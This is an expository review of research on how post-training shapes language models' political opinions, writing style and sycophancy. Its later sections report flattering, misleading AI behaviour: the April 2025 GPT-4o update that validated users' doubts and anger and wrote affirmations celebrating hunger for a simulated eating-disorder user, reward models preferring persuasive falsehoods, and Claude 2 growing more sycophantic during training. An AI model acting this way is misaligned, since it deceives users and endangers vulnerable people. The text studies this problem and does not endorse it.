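OpinionQA covers only the United States. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) looked beyond the US in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, using nine models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They could test most of these models both after SFT and after preference fine-tuning.

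The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The model had to guess the word from the conversation. Base models were right only about 5% to 8% of the time, whether the speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian. In one Mistral model, SFT raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Accuracy rose for all three dialects, but the gaps between them grew from about 1 point to as many as 17. Preference fine-tuning then changed accuracy much less, though one model made a further significant gain only in American English.

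Results for other languages were better than the developers' focus on English would suggest. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly. On a second test, which required finding the answer in a passage, two of the four finished assistants improved in most languages, but Zephyr got worse in six. Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. About 13% of Tülu 2's data was non-English, mostly by accident, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's.

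They also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', while Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. Every model they tested moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Nigeria, China and Jordan, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

The reward model used to train Starling, one of the assistants, had strong preferences among countries. Ryan and colleagues had it score each country as the answer to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking closely matched how Americans rate countries in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll. Starling's own ranking, however, stayed close to its base model's, probably because few training prompts asked about countries and the reward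 model's preferences therefore had little chance to affect the answers.

### Which stage of training sets the opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested the stages directly by training small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They asked the models 550 open questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 subjects, and had GPT-4o classify each free-form answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

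SFT changed the answers early and sometimes substantially, in a direction that depended on the data. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in the smallest Llama model. Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions with mostly supportive answers, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15, though neither dataset was designed to teach political views.

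Preference fine-tuning on two popular datasets then changed the answers less, though calling the effect minimal, as Bhatia and colleagues do, is a little too strong. On climate change, ordinary RLHF raised support by 0.20, more than the change on immigration that they had attributed to Alpaca. Their explanation for the generally small shifts is still convincing. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so annotators' choices contain little information about opinions.

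To check this, they generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO now made a stance that was already common after SFT much more common, but only partly established one that had been rare. RLHF barely changed the answers on immigration, though it changed them more with a weaker KL penalty. Preference fine-tuning can therefore change a model's opinions, but only if the paired answers express different opinions and training lets the model move far enough from its starting point.

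### Defaults in models of 2025 and 2026

The left-of-centre default persists in models newer than those in the OpinionQA study. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three political questionnaires, and all six leaned left on all three. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties, 70% to 77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

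This reversed when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", with the share falling to between 14% and 43%. Substituting a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%, and substituting an academic auditor made almost no difference. These results contrast sharply with those from 2023, but the tests differ. The newer one shows that answers moved closer to one party than the other, while the older one measured how well a model reproduced the full range of a group's views.

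Törnberg and Schimmel think the default answers are partly sycophancy towards the sort of person who sends questionnaires to a language model. When asked what the person behind an unmarked question wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. This is suggestive, but a model with a left-leaning default might give the same reply by repeating its own answer. The prompt is also ambiguous, because a model could read "as a conservative Republican" as a request to answer in that role, which would make this partly a persona test.

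Developers' own tests instead measure whether a model treats the two political sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests for persuasive essays for and against the same healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both requests in a pair got equally helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The judge's standard affected Llama 4's score the most. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as judge sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

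Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed. Since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. But the scores don't isolate the effect of that training, because the Claude models also ran with a system prompt asking for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic found that such prompts can make a substantial difference.

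OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-5 to score answers to about 500 open-ended questions worded from several political positions. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, though, so we can infer little from this figure about political conversations.

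### Do survey answers predict open-ended replies?

Hardly anyone uses a chatbot by giving it a list of lettered options, which is a serious objection to OpinionQA and its successors. OpenAI argues that such tests cover a narrow range of uses and miss bias in framing or emphasis. The format can also force an opinion that a model would not otherwise give. OpenAI's feedback-trained models had been encouraged to avoid taking sides, yet refusal rates in the 2023 study were as low as 1% to 2%. Formatting also affects the answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied it across 300 configurations and found that models' most common answers to economic questions leaned left on 50% to 71% of items, where 50% is chance.

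Defenders of surveys can reply that only a poll shows how real people divide on the same question, which we need to know to say whose opinions a model gives. The lean also appears in the same direction in other formats. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played scenarios with several stages, and seven leaned left, by 19 to 39 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The eighth, Grok, had no statistically significant lean. The Stanford Graduate School of Business also reports that Andrew Hall and two co-authors found users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many of them more neutral.

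Surveys give reasonable evidence about the direction of a default, but poor evidence about how often users will encounter it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could lean left on a questionnaire and still score 94% for even-handedness because a model may favour one side when it has to pick a multiple-choice answer, yet write equally good essays for both. Since a sentence in the prompt can reverse the questionnaire result, the evidence from these newer models supports only the weakest kind of claim, about what happens when the user gives no other instruction.

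### Who the annotators are, and what they are for

Developers who want different defaults could ask different people to rate answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 models and rate the answers, with no guidelines on what counted as good. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to concern the participant's values or a controversial subject.

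The ranking of models depended on the people and the subject. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversation, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Mistral-7B rose seven places when the ranking included only participants from Africa. Some disagreement remained even when people asked the same question, such as whether God exists. With samples of 100 people, chance strongly affected which of the top ten models came first. Even the most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite out of four.

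Someone therefore has to decide whose ratings count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that this depends on the annotators' purpose. They may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide because of whom they represent. Each purpose calls for a different way of hiring annotators and handling disagreement among them.

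| Purpose | Whom to hire | How to check their work | What to do when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers | Treat it as error and keep one answer |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether they agree with one another | Usually follow the majority |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't test for agreement | Record how many hold each view |
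| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Don't test for agreement | Use a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

Suppose 73 of 100 annotators want a model to stay neutral on abortion and 27 want it to take a side. If the designers are using annotators only to extend their own judgement, they can overrule all 100. If they want to know what the community thinks, they need the 73-to-27 split, because reducing it to "neutral is better" loses information. If the annotators have the authority to decide, the designers should follow the outcome even if they dislike it, though fairness may require giving a minority group extra weight.

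Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On that view, an unrepresentative group of contractors is a defect only if the company presents their choices as the public's. Coyne would use extension for questions of style, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies.

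One objection is that people can't have real authority over a company that hires and instructs them. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them to decide. The comparison works only if the company commits to accepting decisions it dislikes, and paying for a representative sample does not commit it to that.

To influence a model's opinions, a representative panel would also need to compare answers that disagree politically. In standard preference data, the two answers usually take the same political stance, so the panel would have few chances to express a view. It would probably need a say in the example answers used for SFT too.

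## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: how raters' taste for long, formatted answers shapes style

In April 2025, Meta entered its new model Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Maverick ranked second in the votes, but Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" rather than the version it released for public download. The released version ranked 32nd when the site tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

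The two ranks make the difference between the versions look larger than it was, because neighbouring models' scores were often very close. But the experimental version's answers were clearly longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Testers elsewhere found that Llama 4 performed worse than its Arena rank suggested, even with the system prompt Meta recommended, so that prompt evidently didn't make the released version behave like the experimental one.

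Chatbot Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they changed their policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the old rules had not specifically forbidden customised entries. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name but had not mentioned that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model.

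### Separating style from content

The site already had a method for estimating how much style contributes to a model's rank. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes this method, called style control. The Arena scores models with the Bradley-Terry formula, to which style control adds terms for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + sum of (weight × style difference)

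LMSYS divides each style difference by the total for the two answers, for example (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), then rescales it so that the weights are comparable. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting the scores and weights together estimates how each model would do if all answers had the same length and formatting.

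Length had a weight of 0.249, far more than lists (0.031), headers (0.024) or bold type (0.019). If two models are otherwise equal, an answer one unit longer on the rescaled length measure has a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. In the overall ranking of August 2024, style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

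Style control moved the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain just a small part of its lead over the released version. Tone may explain some more. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also from April 2025, added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, as classified by a Gemini model, to the analysis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental Maverick again dropped in rank. Emojis had almost no effect once the analysis accounted for the other features, so Maverick's emojis probably won it few votes. The rest of the gap could come from better content or from unmeasured features of style.

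Style control can also overcorrect. A step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, and the method could then count some of the improvement as style. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials to solve it.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Raters' taste for long, formatted answers also enters training through preference data. Bhatia and colleagues found that paired answers often differ more in style than in opinion. Much of what a reward model can learn from such pairs is therefore style.

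In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length alone. They trained Llama 7B, a small and now very old model, on three sets of preference data. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each group. They also ran RLHF with the reward model replaced by a simple formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen, longer length.

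| Preference data | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT model, normal RLHF | Win rate over SFT model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: general questions, human judgements | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack: technical questions, website upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD: conversations, model-generated pairs | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

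On WebGPT, almost all the extra reward came from writing longer answers. A reward based only on length did about as well as a trained reward model on all three datasets. OpenAI models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the model trained only for length won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

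The annotators' preference for length was mild. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through training and found that their confidence stayed low on most pairs and rose mainly on those where the longer answer had won. Nearly all of their confident errors favoured the longer answer. Length is easy to detect and predicts the preferred answer slightly more often than not, so a reward model that cannot easily detect quality can come to rely on it.

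No remedy for excess length worked in every setting. Tripling the KL penalty almost halved the length of WebGPT answers but reduced the reward. Removing preference pairs until length gave no advantage worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from normal RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's bias towards length remained almost as strong as before.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that human voters and GPT-4 both tended to prefer answers with lists, bold type and exclamation marks, and that GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the human voters did not. To rule out differences in content, the researchers removed one feature from each answer and had models compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 90% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and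 the one with a list 76%. Reward models varied more, and one chose bold type 96% of the time but emojis only 15%. A developer who uses a model as annotator may therefore introduce a preference for emojis into the training data that human annotators would not have.

Very few examples are enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added pairs in which the only difference was that the preferred answer had a list. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about one pair in 700, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold type, adding such pairs at 0.7% of the data raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

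Training then amplified the bias, most of all online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. After one round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts, the model's bias towards bold type and lists was about as strong as after ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds strengthened it. The researchers attribute this to adding bold type being much easier than improving an answer. A model that writes new answers during training has more chances to learn this.

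Deleting all formatted answers from the data is a poor solution. In one experiment, it removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. Training the reward model to score quality and formatting separately worked better. Its preference for bold type fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy. These experiments used small models and preferences the researchers had planted. They show that the mechanism works, but not how much of any commercial assistant's style it explains.

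### What happens to fiction

People also complain that AI fiction is flat, which is harder to measure than lists and bold type. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 40% to 90% of each story and had them continue it. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They compared the human endings with continuations from four points in the training of OLMo 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

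| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts between sentences | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The first measure is high when a story stays with one subject for several sentences and then changes abruptly, and low when it moves on in equal steps. It fell at every stage until RLVR, which barely changed it. The base model's stories were more emotional than human ones, and the final model's were less. A classifier labelled 20% of human sentences as conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. It labelled 29% of human sentences as neutral, compared with 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's.

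Variation in style fell most between the base model and SFT, but the prompt also changed at that step, from a text to continue to an instruction in chat format. The step from SFT to DPO is a cleaner comparison, and variation fell by about 42% there. So preference fine-tuning made the style more uniform, even if it was not the only cause.

The study found that the final model continued stories in nearly the same style whether the opening came from *The New Yorker* or StoryStar. On a measure where zero means identical style, the largest gap between human stories from two sources was 0.61, while the largest gap between the model's continuations was 0.01. This compares human writing with the finished assistant, though, so it doesn't show how much of the loss of variety came from preference fine-tuning.

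Li and colleagues argue that training does more than remove excess emotion and make the style consistent, as a good editor would. They point out that the model overshot human levels of emotion and moved furthest from *The New Yorker*, the source with the most professional editing. Their argument is reasonable, but no readers judged the stories, so we don't know whether people would find them worse. The cause is also unclear. Annotators may prefer conventional prose, but SFT data full of practical writing could have a similar effect, and the study didn't test these explanations separately.

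### Do model judges reinforce the style?

Replacing human annotators with models could create a feedback loop. A model trained towards predictable prose might favour such prose when it judges, which would make the next model's writing even more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at different stages of training. Each version wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

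The researchers measured how predictable a story was by calculating the probability another model gave to each successive token. SFT made Zephyr's stories 25% less surprising when scored by OLMo-2's base model, and they were still 24% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2's stories, the reductions were 9% after SFT and 7% after DPO. SFT therefore caused nearly all of the general increase in predictability. DPO still had an effect, because each family's own final model gave the DPO stories much higher probability than the SFT ones. Preference fine-tuning seems to have made the writing more typical of its own model family without making it more predictable to an outside model.

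The judges changed much less. Training raised no judge's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point when the question was which story was better. The estimate is uncertain because there were only ten writing prompts, and a rise of up to about 5 points is possible for the pairs that differed most. The pairs also mixed stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictability is hard to separate from a preference for later models' stories. Still, these two small model families showed no sign of the feared loop.

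Training did change how the judges responded to length. Zephyr's preference for longer stories grew, while OLMo-2 came to favour shorter ones when asked which was better and longer ones when asked which was more creative. Both base models could tell a story from the same words in random order. The trained judges all passed this test when asked which text was better, but none did so reliably when asked which was more creative. On that question, Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Developers who use small models to grade creative writing should therefore check the wording of the question and correct for length before worrying about a hidden bias towards predictable text.

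### Overused words and the recognisable AI style

Many readers think they can recognise AI text from a few signs, such as the word "delve" or frequent em dashes. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes these as rules of thumb that may lead people to overlook less famous features of the style. A word's frequency in finished assistants can't establish the common explanation that annotators liked it, because pretraining or the example answers used for SFT could also have introduced it. A better test would be whether the word appears more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and whether the preference-trained model uses it more than the SFT model does.

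Preference data seems to cause some of the repetition in AI stories. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno, who traced the stories' recurring names, settings and professions to preference data rather than to pretraining text. That makes the same explanation plausible for the overuse of "delve", though character names and verbs may not spread in the same way.

The style goes well beyond individual words. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their finished assistants continue the same human-written openings, from news articles to fiction, and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%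 respectively. The format of the prompts caused some of this difference, but when three assistants received the same raw text as their base models, Pangram-style detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the assistants. Detectors therefore largely pick up the effects of training after the base model rather than features of machine writing in general.

The researchers then tried to remove the style from inside the assistants, with a method they call PASTA. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. They averaged these lists over text from the assistant and over text from the base model, then subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that points from the base model towards the assistant. While the assistant writes, PASTA removes the part of each internal list x that lies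 along this direction:

new x = x − (x · v) v

This involves no retraining. Twenty-five example texts were enough to find the direction, and the researchers chose the layer at which the method most reduced Pangram's detection rate. They tested the method on 500 new texts per model. For seven of the eleven assistants, Pangram's detection rate fell by at least 73 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B went from 100% to 2%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 99.8% to about 27%. Random directions hardly changed the rate, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. Detection rates also fell for most of the other detectors, which weren't used to choose the layer.

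The method barely worked on two assistants from the Allen Institute, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, where Pangram's detection rate fell by only about 6 points. Perhaps their training spread the style over many directions. A single "AI style" direction doesn't hold for every training recipe. Even where the method works, the direction reflects all the training after pretraining, so we can't use it to measure how much annotators contributed.

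Removing it also lowered quality somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, still preferred PASTA's text to the base model's 66% of the time for fluency and 95% for relevance, but it rated the unmodified assistants higher on both. In the examples the researchers read, PASTA's text was often more direct and less formatted, but sometimes lost detail or coherence. Style and quality are partly linked inside these models, much as length and quality are in the Arena's votes.

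### Asking for another style, and editing by hand

Some parts of the default style, such as the usual assistant tone, change readily on request. On Chatbot Arena, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. As Arena suggests, this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and vote for the one that does.

Other parts of the default style are harder to change. The story openings in Li and colleagues' experiment were long samples of the style to continue, yet the differences between them had little effect on the final model's output. Nik Khah and Bahreini explicitly asked Zephyr for stories to which it would assign a probability under 10%, but the stories came out longer and no less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did make them less predictable, but also less coherent. Rating the stories without knowing which were which, the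 researchers gave all four ordinary stories they read 5 out of 5 for coherence, and the four high-temperature ones 2, 3, 4 and 4. For example, one high-temperature story described a river on a map as not having existed for centuries, then a paragraph later claimed that somebody must have erased it.

This is limited evidence that the style persists when users ask for something else. Zephyr is a small model from 2023, and asking for improbable text is more unusual than asking for short sentences or a particular author's style. A better prompt or a newer model might well change the style more.

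If a prompt doesn't produce the right style, users can edit the text themselves. Baumler and colleagues tested how well this works with 81 people, on writing where a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each participant wrote some texts alone and edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for others. Participants supplied the details for the drafts so that they could concentrate on style, and had to spend at least two minutes on each.

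The researchers measured style with a model that places texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the participant's own style and somewhat further from the language model's. But the edited texts were still 1.4 standard deviations closer to the language model's style than to the participant's. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than their own author's unassisted writing. Participants had made individual changes, such as replacing "assistance" with "help" or "cozy" with "comfortable", but left much of the shared style in place.

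Participants mostly didn't notice. On average, they rated the edited texts as representing their style as well as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. They may have missed features that the measure detected, or the measure may count features that people don't consider part of their voice. The measure also compared texts from different tasks, such as vows and letters, which could make anyone's style look less consistent. The experiment shows how much of the default style survives ordinary editing, but it didn't test prompts that asked o4-mini to imitate the participant or gave it a sample of their writing.

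## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a test reported by Bloomberg and cited in DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

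The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects the result. The April update added the thumbs ratings as a signal and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

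This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.2 and 1. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.92 to 0.46. Changing only the weights, so that the two signals count equally, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.70 to 0.60.

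OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed only too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so we know what OpenAI suspects but not how much the ratings contributed.

Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, a practice John Schulman has questioned. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do.

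### Why the tests passed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and checked the model for safety problems. Experienced staff talked to it at length. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in ordinary use. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model.

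None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some staff said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because its test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. It used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test whether it gives better answers or flatters them.

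OpenAI responded by promising to block releases over behavioural problems, including problems with personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Well before this update, researchers had found that annotators tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula much like the one behind style control to predict from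 these labels which answer annotators had chosen.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so annotators' preference for agreement was mild, like their preference for length. They also favoured truthful answers.

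Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours agreement over truth. They collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers endorsing them. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

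The researchers made these tests deliberately difficult by picking each false answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections were also less detailed than the false answers, so the 95% figure partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. The 45% figure is better evidence that a persuasive falsehood can beat a good correction.

However, agreement is often the right response, and an annotator who prefers it when the user's claim is true is not rewarding flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. The table shows how often the preferred answer in three public datasets was the one that agreed more with the user.

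| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to the site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

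Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it concerned claims that deserved agreement. The main exception was Chatbot Arena, whose visitors favoured agreement much more strongly when a moral claim was invalid. They were rating answers to their own prompts, which fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. They also point out that harmless data could still do damage, because if most of the claims in a dataset are true, a reward model may learn that agreement is usually preferred and then reward agreement with false claims as well.

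### When training increases sycophancy

A preference for agreement in the reward model doesn't always make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does, starting from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β). Suppose a user makes a false claim, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Training makes agreement more common exactly when

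average of exp(reward / β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(reward / β) over correcting answers

Both averages weight the answers by their probability before training. When β is large, training changes the model only a little, and the condition depends on which group has the higher average reward. When β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

For example, suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, but the tenth is unusually persuasive and earns 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. With light training (β = 10), agreement falls slightly, to 19%, but with heavy training (β = 0.5), it rises to 58%. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy in light training and greatly increase it in heavy training. A model that seldom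 agreed to begin with is affected less. If the model in this example had started at 1%, the heavy training would have raised agreement only to about 5%.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

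They then sampled several answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the rest. An RLHF-trained version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version. Since the reward favoured corrections on most prompts, the developer's choice of training prompts matters a great deal.

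The development of Claude 2 had also given mixed results. When Sharma and colleagues used its reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about authorship and to praise work that users said they liked.

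Some sycophancy was already present when that reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and SFT probably contribute too. But the reward model did not train it out, though one that strongly penalised sycophancy should have.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in such agreement while changing the RLHF result as little as possible. But agreement can be implicit, which makes it hard to detect, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

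Using a model as the judge does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised the value, and again with instructions that favoured its opposite.

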